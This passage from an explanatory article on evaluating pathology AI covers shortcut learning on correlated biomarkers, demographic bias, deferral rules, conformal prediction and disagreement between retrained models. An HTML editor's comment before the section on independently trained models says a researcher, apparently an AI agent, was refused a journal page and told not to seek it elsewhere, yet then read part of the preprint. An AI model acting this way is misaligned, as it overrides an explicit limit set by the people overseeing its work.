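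They first measured which biomarkers occurred together more or less often than expected by chance. They then took a model trained to predict one biomarker and calculated its AUROC separately in patients with and without a linked trait. The linked traits included other mutations, tumour grade and *tumour mutational burden*, the number of mutations in the tumour. Because a small subgroup can have a low AUROC by chance, they also ran permutation tests. Researchers usually run such a test by shuffling the subgroup labels among patients thousands of times and counting how often a random subgroup's AUROC is as low as the real one's.

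Models that predict MSI did substantially worse when Dawood and colleagues split the patients by BRAF status, and models that predict BRAF status did worse when the team split the patients by MSI. In breast cancer, a model that predicts the status of the oestrogen receptor, a protein doctors test for when choosing hormone treatment, did much worse on tumours with a CDH1 mutation.

Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, the referees' reports and the replies to them, gives figures for TP53, a gene that normally restrains tumour growth. Dawood and colleagues trained models on endometrial cancers from TCGA and tested them on a second public collection, CPTAC. Both models below use slide embeddings from the foundation model TITAN, but one predicts only TP53 while the other predicts several biomarkers at once.

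| Model and test data | AUROC, all tumours | AUROC, high-grade only |
|---|---|---|
| TP53 alone, TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Several biomarkers, TCGA | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| TP53 alone, CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers, CPTAC | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Part of each model's score came from telling high-grade tumours from low-grade ones, but on TCGA the models kept most of their score above chance when tested only on high-grade tumours. Scores fell more when the models were tested on a different collection, CPTAC. Dawood and colleagues attribute these larger falls to a different link between grade and TP53 in CPTAC. Tissue preparation could also have contributed, since at least the colon samples in CPTAC were frozen fresh instead of fixed in formalin.

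Another TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA and 0.36 on those in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. Dawood and colleagues again point to grade, because TP53 mutations were more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA and less frequent in CPTAC. Grade can't be the whole explanation, because a model that recognised only high grade would score 0.5 among tumours that are all high-grade. To score 0.36, the model would have to respond to some finer difference in appearance whose association with TP53 mutations is reversed in CPTAC, unless the result is partly chance.

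The most useful comparison for a buyer is between the network and tumour grade, which pathologists already record. Dawood and colleagues checked how well grade alone predicts each biomarker. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for certain tasks, deep networks reached just over 80% and grade alone about 75%. The university calls these accuracy scores, though the study mainly used AUROC. If they are AUROCs, grade alone achieves about five-sixths of the network's advantage over guessing.

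### What the reviewers disputed

One reviewer asked whether the particular models caused the problem, since other groups had reported good results from networks that predict many biomarkers together. Dawood and colleagues responded by adding the TITAN models, and the pattern persisted. One outdated architecture is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although all the models learned from archives with the same correlations.

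A second reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results, so Dawood and colleagues repeated the breast cancer analysis on 717 White patients. AUROC for the oestrogen receptor was 0.85 overall and 0.66 among grade 1 tumours, so race can't account for the drop. They also trained separate models within each grade, and the AUROC for TP53 in breast cancer fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. This is weaker evidence than the stratified tests because each model was trained on fewer slides.

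The third reviewer called the paper excellent but asked how accurate a model must be to change patient care. Dawood and colleagues declined to name a single threshold. They said a model used to choose which patients to test should be accurate enough to do so safely, and that its accuracy should be stable across grades and mutational burdens. A model meant to replace a molecular test, they said, would have to match that test in prospective studies at several sites. Only this reviewer, the most favourable of the three, reported on the revised paper before Nature Biomedical Engineering accepted it.

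### Confounder or consequence

A lower score in stratified testing shows that the model relied on something associated with grade, but not that this was a mistake. Suppose a mutation makes tumours grow in a more disordered way and so raises their grade. Grade is then an effect of the mutation and real evidence of it. Testing within one grade removes that evidence, so even a model that used only the mutation's effects could score lower.

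In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) treat microsatellite instability (MSI) as a correlated trait that a network may detect instead of the target mutation. They trained one network to predict many mutations in bowel cancer, using 731 patients. In the first test, on 645 other patients, AUROC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. Among microsatellite-stable tumours, the mutation scores barely separated mutated from unmutated cases, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70. The BRAF scores were too low for stable tumours with the mutation and too high for MSI tumours without it. For KRAS, whose mutations are rarer in MSI tumours, the errors were reversed.

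These results closely match those of Dawood and colleagues, but Gustav and colleagues call the MSI appearance "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder". They think several linked mutations produce a shared appearance, within which the network also detects fainter signs of each mutation. Li, Kawakami and colleagues (2006) provide independent evidence for such signs in *BRAF mutations are associated with distinctive clinical, pathological and molecular features*, which found that BRAF mutations are associated with particular tumour features regardless of MSI status.

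Whether the MSI look is a confounder or a consequence matters less for treatment than it may seem, because either way a doctor who wants to give a BRAF drug has to know whether the patient has the mutation. In the invented example, the MSI detector misses 40 of the 100 patients who have it.

Gustav and colleagues also showed that withholding the MSI label doesn't solve the problem. When they retrained the network without MSI as a target, AUROC for BRAF fell only from 0.77 to 0.76 in one group of patients and from 0.83 to 0.82 in another. The retrained network still had labels for other traits that often accompany MSI, such as a very high number of mutations, and it could have learned the same shared appearance from those.

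### Why finding a tumour is an easier case

Biological shortcuts are less of a threat when the target itself is visible. In *Deceptive learning in histopathology*, Shahamatdar, Saeed-Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 221 whole-slide images from patients with lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer. The tasks included telling tumours with a KRAS mutation from those with an EGFR mutation, and finding the tumour in the tissue. The researchers called a network's strategy deceptive if it scored well through a correlation that had nothing to do with the target.

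The networks did better than chance on the mutation task, but they did so by recognising tumour subtypes, which differ in growth pattern and in how often they carry each mutation. Shahamatdar and colleagues then tested them on tissue obtained by laser capture microdissection, which cuts selected cells out of a section, and the networks failed. Tissue prepared this way looks different from an ordinary slide, so distribution shift may explain some of the failure.

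Tumour detection remained reliable, unlike mutation prediction, and the networks could locate the tumour in the tissue. Pathologists define a tumour largely by how its cells and glands look, so its defining features are visible on the slide and a person can check the location. A mutation is a change in DNA that may leave little trace in the tissue, so a correlated trait can easily be the strongest cue available. The evidence against mutation predictors therefore doesn't apply directly to cancer detectors such as Paige Prostate.

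### Demographic shortcuts

Patients' age, sex and race can be linked to disease in the same way. A Harvard Medical School team led by Kun-Hsing Yu tested four pathology models on slides of 20 cancer types (Caruso, *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*). In about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, accuracy differed between groups defined by self-reported race, gender or age. For example, the models had more trouble distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in men, and breast cancer subtypes in younger patients.

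The team proposes three causes for the differences in accuracy between groups. Some groups supplied fewer training slides, but accuracy sometimes differed even when the numbers were similar. Some cancers are also more common in certain groups, so the models became better at diagnosing them there. A model may also detect signs of a mutation and use them as a proxy for the type of cancer. This proxy works less well in groups where the mutation is rarer, just as the MSI detector works less well among Lynch patients.

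Yu concludes that the models extract demographic information from slides and rely on it. A gap in accuracy between groups doesn't prove this, since one group's tumours may be harder to classify. Comparing patients with the same subtype, grade and hospital would help separate the two explanations.

The team's correction, FAIR-Path, trains the network with contrastive learning, the approach behind SPECTRA, to push the embeddings of different cancers apart while playing down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that it reduced the disparities by around 88%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the figure as "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best result rather than a typical one. A disparity can shrink because accuracy rises for the worse-served group or because it falls for the better-served group, so a hospital should ask for each group's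 accuracy before and after the correction.

Changing the encoder may also help. In 2024, Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* described a study in which larger foundation models partly reduced such disparities.

### Running the check

The check starts with a list of traits that are linked to the target and could affect how the slide looks. For a BRAF model, these would include MSI, grade, mutational burden, age, sex and the tumour's position in the bowel. A pathologist and a geneticist should write the list before anyone sees the results, because a trait that nobody lists will go undetected, as in hidden stratification. Dawood and colleagues want developers to publish how often biomarkers occur together in their training and test data, which would make the list easier to write.

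The tester then calculates the model's performance within each level of each trait. Alternatively, the tester can use matching, pairing every mutated tumour with an unmutated one of the same MSI status and grade. In the invented example, matching would give 100 mutated and 100 unmutated tumours, with 60 MSI cases in each group, and the MSI detector's AUROC would fall to 0.5.

Either way, the subgroups can be small. Of the 1,000 tumours in the example, only 40 are both stable and mutated. If a model scored 0.65 on the stable tumours, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.74, so the tester couldn't tell a weak signal from a fairly good one. Dawood and colleagues advise planning the number of patients for each subgroup instead of for the study as a whole.

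Splitting by several traits at once soon leaves empty groups, since four yes-or-no traits already make 16. A regression avoids this. The tester fits one formula to what the pathologist already has, then adds the model's score $s$:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{grade} + b_2 \cdot \text{MSI} + b_3 \cdot s.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a mutation, and the tester estimates the weights $b$ on one set of patients and measures AUROC on another. The tester then reports the *gain*, which is the AUROC with $s$ minus the AUROC without it, along with its confidence interval. In the example, MSI status alone gives an AUROC of 0.74. Adding a model that only detects MSI would leave it at 0.74, while adding the one that weakly detects BRAF mutations would raise it to 0.81.

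The baseline should contain only the information the hospital would have at that point. It can include grade, which comes with every report, but it should include MSI only if the hospital routinely tests for it. A hospital that doesn't should still stratify the results by MSI, because the model's performance may depend on MSI status.

### When a correlated trait is good enough

A reviewer asked why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate prediction of oestrogen-receptor status when a standard antibody stain measures the receptor directly. Dawood and colleagues agree that slide-based models shouldn't replace such tests in routine care. They suggest using the models to choose whom to test further, to study old samples with too little tissue left for testing, and to aid drug development. In those roles, a correlated trait can be useful evidence.

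Suppose the hospital in the example can afford only 160 BRAF tests. Testing tumours at random would find 16 mutations on average, while testing the 160 that the MSI detector flags would find 60. The detector therefore helps the hospital choose which tumours to test, even though it detects MSI rather than BRAF mutations, and the test still confirms the mutation before any patient receives a BRAF drug.

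That advantage depends on the local correlation. If only 13% of MSI tumours had the mutation, the low end of the published range, and the rate in stable tumours stayed the same, the 160 tests would find about 21 mutations, compared with about 10 if the tumours were chosen at random. A hospital that uses a model this way should occasionally test some tumours the model doesn't flag, to learn how many mutations are being missed.

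The case for using the model is much weaker if the hospital could test everyone and uses the model to save money. The 40 mutations it would miss all belong to patients with stable tumours. *How the BRAF V600E Mutation Defines a Distinct Subgroup of Colorectal Cancer* (Bond and Whitehall, 2018) describes BRAF-mutated stable tumours as aggressive, with poor outcomes. Using the model would therefore deny testing to the patients with the mutation who tend to do worst.

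## Recognising unfamiliar diseases and uncertain cases

A network that relies on real signs of disease can still be given a slide of a disease that wasn't in its training data. A classifier trained to tell two types of lung cancer apart will label every slide as one of them, including a slide of lymphoma. It should instead flag such a case and *defer*, leaving the diagnosis to a pathologist.

### Why a high probability is no safeguard

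The simplest rule is to defer whenever the highest output probability is low. But that probability only compares the diagnoses on the list. The network computes a score $z_k$ for each diagnosis and converts the scores with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

Scores of 5 for adenocarcinoma and 1 for squamous cell carcinoma give adenocarcinoma a probability of 98%. Scores of −5 and −9 also give 98%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the formula can't assign any probability to "neither".

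In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) tried a better measure of certainty for these two cancers. They ran each tile through the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and used the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. On lung cancers from CPTAC, a standard network was right for 85.3% of patients, while the new one was right for 97.5% of those it classified with high confidence. The team then ran the new network on 4,015 slides of tumours from other organs, for which neither answer could be correct. It still gave 862 of them (21.5%) a high-confidence label.

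Calibrating the probabilities doesn't solve the problem. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out cases. A constant of 2 lowers the 98% above to 88%, but it does the same for the lymphoma. Calibrated probabilities are accurate only on average, over cases like the held-out ones, which included no lymphomas.

A well-calibrated model can also be uninformative. If half of all slides show cancer, a model that gives every slide a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports a milder example from retinal images. Of five models, the one with the smallest average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy had the worst Brier score (0.67, against 0.52 to 0.58 for the others). The Brier score measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true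 answer.

### Learning what is common

In *anomaly detection*, a network learns what common findings look like and flags whatever departs from them. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to stomach and colon biopsies from the Charité hospital in Berlin. The ten most common findings made up about 90% of the cases. The other 10% contained 56 diseases, many of them cancers. Most of these diseases are too rare to supply enough slides for the usual training.

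Their best method trains a network to separate two groups of tiles. For the stomach, one group shows common stomach findings and the other shows tissue from elsewhere, such as kidney, liver and colon. Neither group includes rare stomach diseases. A tile's anomaly score is the probability that it belongs to the second group, and a slide's score is the average of its highest-scoring tenth of tiles. The training is meant to give the network a boundary so tight around common stomach findings that a stomach lymphoma also falls outside it.

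The choice of outside material matters a great deal. In one comparison on colon slides, AUROC was 0.52 when this material was everyday photographs, which are too easy to tell from tissue. It was 0.83 with tumour slides from TCGA and 0.91 with slides from the Charité itself. TCGA slides differ from the Charité's in staining and resolution, so a network can use those differences to tell the two apart without learning much about tissue.

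| Test slides | Stomach AUROC | Colon AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Charité, Berlin | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| LMU, Munich (different scanner) | 0.945 | 0.859 |

The network gave malignant tumours the highest scores of any group. It failed to recognise pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection visible only as a thin fuzzy line on the tissue surface. It also had trouble with two subtle forms of colitis. Pathologists usually need special stains to identify spirochaetosis and these forms of colitis. Some changes in the arrangement of the colon's glands are hard for anyone to see in a single tile.

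The network could clear 36.2% of stomach cases but only 4.2% of colon cases when the cut-off was low enough to catch every rare finding in the Berlin data. The colon figure rises to 22.3% without the two conditions the network had failed to recognise, but that exclusion was made after the results were known. LMU's *AI in medicine*, a news release about the study, suggests that software could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically.

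That is optimistic, because the Berlin data had 100 slides with rare findings for each organ. By the $3/n$ rule, a cut-off that catches all of them could still miss about 3% of future ones. The detector also doesn't identify which common finding a slide shows, so a second model would have to tell normal stomach from bacterial gastritis.

### Conformal prediction step by step

*Conformal prediction* deals with a different difficulty, cases in which several listed diagnoses are plausible. It turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses, and the user chooses how often the set may leave out the correct one. With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error of 5%, it works as follows:

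1. Set aside 99 slides with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. Run the model on each and compute a score, 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold, since (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new slide, compute the same score for every diagnosis on the list and keep those at or below 0.80, which means those with a probability of at least 20%.

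| New slide | Normal | Bacterial gastritis | Chemical gastritis | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 93% | 5% | 2% | Normal |
| Ambiguous case | 55% | 38% | 7% | Normal, bacterial gastritis |
| Lymphoma | 3% | 91% | 6% | Bacterial gastritis |

A hospital can accept single diagnoses and defer the rest. In the last row, though, the set is wrong and the hospital has no warning, because lymphoma isn't on the list.

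Using the 95th score gives the set a 95% chance of including the correct diagnosis, provided the new slide comes from the same source as the 99. The new slide's score for the correct diagnosis is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs, and in 95 of those positions it is no higher than the 95th smallest.

### What the guarantee covers

Written out, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{correct diagnosis is in the set}) \ge 0.95,$$

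where the probability is over the random draw of both the calibration cases and the new case. For one particular group of 99 calibration slides, the true figure will usually lie between about 90% and 98%.

The guarantee holds only on average across cases, not for each patient or disease. If the sets include the correct diagnosis for 99% of common cases and 59% of rare ones, and a tenth of cases are rare, the average is still 95%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the same warning about subgroups. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, but at 5% tolerated error this requires at least 19 calibration cases per diagnosis, and there may be fewer for rare diseases.

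In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) used conformal prediction with separate thresholds for benign and cancerous prostate biopsies and a tolerated error of 0.1%. On 794 biopsies from the training laboratory, the network alone made 14 errors. With conformal prediction it made one and deferred 175 biopsies (22%), or about 13 for each error avoided. The result is good, but the calibration set was too small for the stated tolerance. Under the usual rule, a 0.1% tolerance requires at least 999 calibration cases of each class, and the study had 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies. With the highest score as the threshold, 366 cases support a guarantee of 366/367, or about 99.7%.

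The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested this on CAMELYON17, a successor to the CAMELYON16 lymph-node data. The guarantee failed when the images changed, and also when only the mix of diagnoses changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 of the changed images restored it.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney-disease models on a new population. The prediction sets included the correct answer for only 22% to 25% of patients, against a target of 90%. For two of the models, nearly every set contained only one answer, so about three-quarters of patients got a confident wrong answer. A hospital that checks a sample of sets against final diagnoses would quickly notice such a drop. Olsson and colleagues estimated that 49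 biopsies were enough to detect a harmful change of scanner, and that 10 to 12 were enough to detect a change of both laboratory and scanner.

Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't limit the error rate among the cases a hospital acts on. Suppose a model with two possible diagnoses leaves out the correct one in 50 of 1,000 cases, exactly the 5% allowed. If it returns both diagnoses for 600 cases and a single diagnosis for the other 400, all 50 errors must be among the single diagnoses, so 12.5% of those are wrong.

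Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* reports this effect for a model that predicts IDH gene mutations from brain-tumour slides. With standard conformal prediction and an allowed error rate of 5%, 9.6% of the tumours selected as mutated had no mutation. The lab's method, StratCP, reduced this to 4.6%. It first selects cases to act on while controlling the expected share of wrong calls among them. It then computes prediction sets for the deferred patients using only calibration cases that the same rule would have deferred, since those are harder than average.

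### TRUECAM

TRUECAM, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, combines anomaly detection and conformal prediction, which compensate for each other's weaknesses. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university whose researchers led the work, describes three parts that developers can add to an existing model. The first detects slides outside the model's scope, the second removes tissue regions too ambiguous to help, and the third uses conformal prediction to keep the error rate within a chosen limit. Uncertain cases go to a pathologist. Screening out unfamiliar slides first matters because the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to them.

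The main test was distinguishing types of non-small cell lung cancer, the task Dolezal and colleagues had used. The team tried TRUECAM on specialised networks and on foundation models, and PolyU reports that models were consistently more accurate and robust with it. The researchers also extended it to breast, brain and kidney cancers and to a task with 46 classes. PolyU's announcement doesn't include error rates or the share of cases deferred, and a hospital would need both to judge the benefit.

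### Judging a deferral rule

A deferral rule ranks cases by certainty, whether it uses an anomaly score, a conformal threshold or disagreement between independently trained models. To judge it, a tester defers the least certain cases in steps and plots the error rate among the remaining cases against the share deferred. An invented network that gets 100 of 1,000 slides wrong might give these points:

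| Share deferred | Errors among the rest | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 60 of 900 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 32 of 800 | 4% |
| 40% | 12 of 600 | 2% |

Deferring at random would leave the error rate at about 10% throughout, and a perfect rule would bring it to zero after deferring 10% of cases. The tester has to use the curve to compare products at the same share of cases deferred, because products advertised with 2% and 4% errors could be the same network with different cut-offs if the first defers 40% of cases and the second 20%. The tester also has to fix the final cut-off on separate data. Dolezal and colleagues note that several earlier studies chose theirs after seeing the uncertainty scores of the validation cases.

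A system can look safe because it defers hard cases. Olsson and colleagues also tested 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, on which the network alone made 44 errors. With conformal prediction it made three, which is 1.7% of all the biopsies. But it deferred 143, so its error rate on the 36 it answered was 8.3%. All 33 correct answers were cancers, and it identified none of the 108 benign biopsies that mimic cancer as benign.

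Deferring those biopsies was the right decision, but the software gave pathologists no help with them. A hospital should therefore ask what share of cases the software defers for each tissue type and patient group. It should also compare the software's error rate with pathologists' error rate on the cases the software answered, because pathologists also make few mistakes on easy slides.

Pathologists still have to diagnose the deferred cases, and they will get some of them wrong. If the invented network defers 400 slides and pathologists misread 5% of them, that adds 20 errors to the network's 12. Olsson and colleagues estimated the combined accuracy of network and pathologists by assuming that experts would read the deferred biopsies, so they didn't measure how pathologists perform on a workload of the hardest cases.

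The review workload can also grow when another hospital adopts the software. With Hetairos, the brain-tumour model, a hospital that planned its staffing around the share of low-confidence cases in Heidelberg could have 50% more cases to review than it expected.

<!-- For the editor: this section leaves out TRUECAM's error rates before and after deferral. Among the supplied pages they appear only in the preprint (S7). The researcher's note says the journal page was refused with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, that part of the preprint was read after that, and that its use is your decision. The TRUECAM passage relies on the PolyU release, plus the publication date in the brief. -->

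## Comparing independently trained models

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy, check it for shortcuts and set a rule for deferring uncertain cases, and still not know whether an equally accurate model would have given its patients the same diagnoses. A developer can find out by training a second network with the same slides, labels and settings but a different *seed*. This number determines the initial weights and the order of the slides, which are both usually random. If the two networks disagree about a slide, its diagnosis depends partly on chance.

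### One training set, many models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with faults that every model learns from the data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. Using the ink improves a network's score on such photographs, so retraining will probably produce the same fault. Underspecification arises when the data don't determine which features a network will use. If gland shape and stain colour predict the label equally well, one random seed may lead to a network that uses gland shape and another to one that uses stain colour, and their scores will match until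 a laboratory changes its stain.

The team looked for this in ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions, which differed only in the random starting weights of some layers. Accuracy varied more between the networks within certain skin types than it did overall. In permutation tests, only the variation in accuracy on type IV, with 798 images, was greater than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). One such result among four tests is weak evidence, and the researchers call it exploratory.

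Their experiment with BERT, an early language model, is more convincing. They pretrained it five times and trained each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, and their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for jobs and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, models from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble each other. Likewise, retraining only a pathology network's aggregator on top of a frozen encoder can't show what would have changed with a different encoder.

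*WILDS* (2020) introduced Camelyon17-WILDS, a test that uses lymph-node tiles from five hospitals. A network has to detect tumour in tiles from a hospital that supplied no training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports results on this test for a range of networks trained from scratch with various seeds. Networks with 95% accuracy on tiles from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the unseen hospital.

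Seeds explain only part of that range because the models also differed in architecture. Averaging ten runs of each model should remove about two-thirds of the spread due to seeds, but the results still varied widely. Strong random changes to the training images narrowed the range considerably but didn't eliminate it. These networks predate pathology foundation models and processed only small tiles, so the range for current products is probably narrower. Still, no one could tell from the usual test score whether a network would work at the new hospital or be useless there.

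Seeds also make it harder to tell which of two training methods is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) simulates comparisons in which each method's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between two methods then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a method that leads by 1 point has roughly a one in four chance of being the worse one, however many cases the test includes. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point lead leaves more than a 5% chance of error. The assumed 1 point comes from studies with at most a few hundred cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation in larger tests. The problem also applies more to methods than to finished products, because a hospital that buys the exact network that was tested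 can use that network's own results, at least until the developer retrains it for an update.

### 1,500 models and the patients they disagree about

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied how retraining changes predictions for individual patients. They used images of blood cells, abdominal CT, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each of these five image types they trained 50 networks of each of four architectures, or 1,000 in all, plus another 500 to study the effect of network size. Each network started from weights learned on everyday photographs, with a new final layer. Within each group of 50, only the random starting weights of that layer differed. None of the images shows a tissue section, but no comparable study of pathology slides has trained as many models.

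The largest accuracy gap between models in the same group was 16 points, for breast ultrasound. That dataset has only 78 validation images and 156 test images, so a gap this large can arise by chance. The researchers calculated a confidence interval for each model's accuracy and counted two models as different only if their intervals didn't overlap. By that criterion, only two of the 1,000 models were worse than the best in their group.

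Overlapping intervals are a lenient standard, as Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose model A is right on 900 of 1,000 images and model B on 880. Their intervals overlap. But if A alone is right on 25 images and B alone on 5, a split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. A paired test, which uses only those 30 images, would show a significant difference between the models. When the researchers ran such a test on one group of abdominal CT models, 88% of the others differed significantly from the best one. This overstates the differences, because the best of 50 models owes some of its lead to luck. Depending on the group, between 35% and 100% of the other models were indistinguishable on the test images from the first one trained. Many of the models, but not nearly all, therefore appear equally good.

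Equally good models can make conflicting predictions for the same patient, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Lockfisch and colleagues call an image unstable if the 50 models in a group don't all give it the same diagnosis. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood-cell models to 50% for one group of breast-ultrasound models.

One dissenting model in 50 is enough to make an image unstable, so the researchers also measure how strongly the models agree. If $n_c$ of $M$ models choose diagnosis $c$, the probability that two models drawn at random agree is

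$$\text{PPA} = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{M(M-1)}.$$

They rescale this so that 0 means the votes are spread as evenly as possible and 1 means they are unanimous:

$$\text{APPA} = \frac{\text{PPA} - \text{PPA}_{\min}}{1 - \text{PPA}_{\min}}.$$

With two possible diagnoses, a vote of 45 to 5 gives a PPA of 0.82. The minimum PPA, from a vote of 25 to 25, is 0.49, so the APPA for the 45 to 5 vote is 0.64. A vote of 49 to 1 has an APPA of 0.92 but still counts as unstable. In the breast-ultrasound group where half the images were unstable, two randomly chosen models disagreed on only 10.6% of the images. This figure matters more to a patient because it is the chance that a retrained model would have given a different diagnosis.

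More accurate networks were usually more stable. Replacing a small version of one architecture with a larger one raised accuracy by 4.4 points on both retinal scans and breast ultrasound, and raised the share of stable images by 9.9 points on retinal scans and 12.8 points on ultrasound. On chest X-rays, neither changed much, but 5.2% of predictions switched between stable and unstable. An update that barely changes the averages can therefore still change which patients get an arbitrary answer.

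An *ensemble*, a group of models that decide together, can detect some of these cases. Lockfisch and colleagues let ensembles of two, five or ten models answer only when all members agreed. Larger ensembles answered fewer cases, but their answers were more consistent and generally more accurate. On abdominal CT, two single ResNet50 models gave the same answer for 95.9% of images. When one ensemble of ten such models answered, a second ensemble gave the same answer 97.5% of the time. That figure is conservative because an abstention by the second ensemble doesn't count as the same answer.

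GleasonAI always returns its ten networks' majority grade, but a developer could report the split alongside it and send close votes to a pathologist.

### Why disagreement can estimate the error rate

Measuring errors requires slides with known diagnoses, but anyone with two models can count their disagreements on unlabelled slides. The error rate and the disagreement rate are equal under one condition. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues compared the two rates on small everyday photographs in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021). In one experiment, networks that differed only in their starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of images on average and disagreed with each other on 30.7%. Networks trained on separate sets of photographs were wrong on 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%.

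The condition is that the ensemble's votes are calibrated. This means that, of all the slides that a share $p$ of the models call cancer, a share $p$ actually show cancer.

Two models drawn at random disagree if the first votes for cancer and the second for benign, or the reverse. The probability is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

A single model can be wrong in two ways. A share $p$ of the slides show cancer, and a share $1-p$ of the models call them benign. The other $1-p$ of the slides are benign, and a share $p$ of the models call them cancer. The error rate is therefore also

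$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

For example, suppose 80% of the models vote for cancer on each of 100 slides, and 80 of those slides do show cancer. On average, a model misses 20% of the 80 cancers and raises false alarms on 80% of the 20 benign slides. That makes 16 errors of each kind, or 32 in all. Two models also disagree on 32 slides on average. The numbers match because the correct diagnosis in a calibrated ensemble behaves like the vote of one more model. They match for any share $p$ of models voting for cancer, so the average error rate equals the average disagreement rate across all slides together.

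### When every model makes the same mistake

Now suppose that the models split evenly on 100 of 1,000 slides and are unanimous on the other 900. Two models drawn at random disagree on half of the 100, so disagreement is 5%. If the unanimous votes are all correct, the models' average error rate is also 5%. But if all the models have learned the same shortcut and it makes them all misclassify 40 of the 900 slides, the average error rate is 9% and disagreement is still 5%.

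Something like this happened with Lockfisch and colleagues' X-ray models. Their results for the ResNet50 architecture allow a direct comparison of the two rates:

| Images | Average error | Two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Abdominal CT | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Retinal scans | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 16.1% | 10.0% |
| Chest X-rays | at least 16.8% | 3.3% |

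Disagreement was lower than the error rate in every row, and on chest X-rays it was at most a fifth of the error rate. The labels may be one reason. The X-ray training data marked some findings as uncertain, and the researchers counted these as present for three conditions and absent for the rest. All the models learned from these converted labels, so they could have learned the same mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues found that the equality between disagreement and test error only sometimes holds when the image type changes. It failed, for example, for networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises. The error estimate is then least reliable when a hospital most needs it. Checking the calibration on new data also requires labelled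 cases, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement, regardless of calibration. If two models disagree on 12% of a new hospital's slides, their average error rate there is at least 6%. Disagreement doesn't set an upper limit on error, since models that never disagree could all be wrong in the same way. A hospital can therefore treat high disagreement on its own slides as a reason to stop and investigate, but it still needs a labelled test when disagreement is low.

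Ensembles that abstain unless all their models agree don't solve this problem either. In the example of 1,000 slides, an ensemble of five models would answer about 906 slides and get 43 wrong. An ensemble of ten would answer 900 and get 40 wrong. The error rate falls from 9% for a single model to 4.8% and then 4.4%, but adding more models won't remove the remaining 40 errors.

### Whether separately built encoders agree

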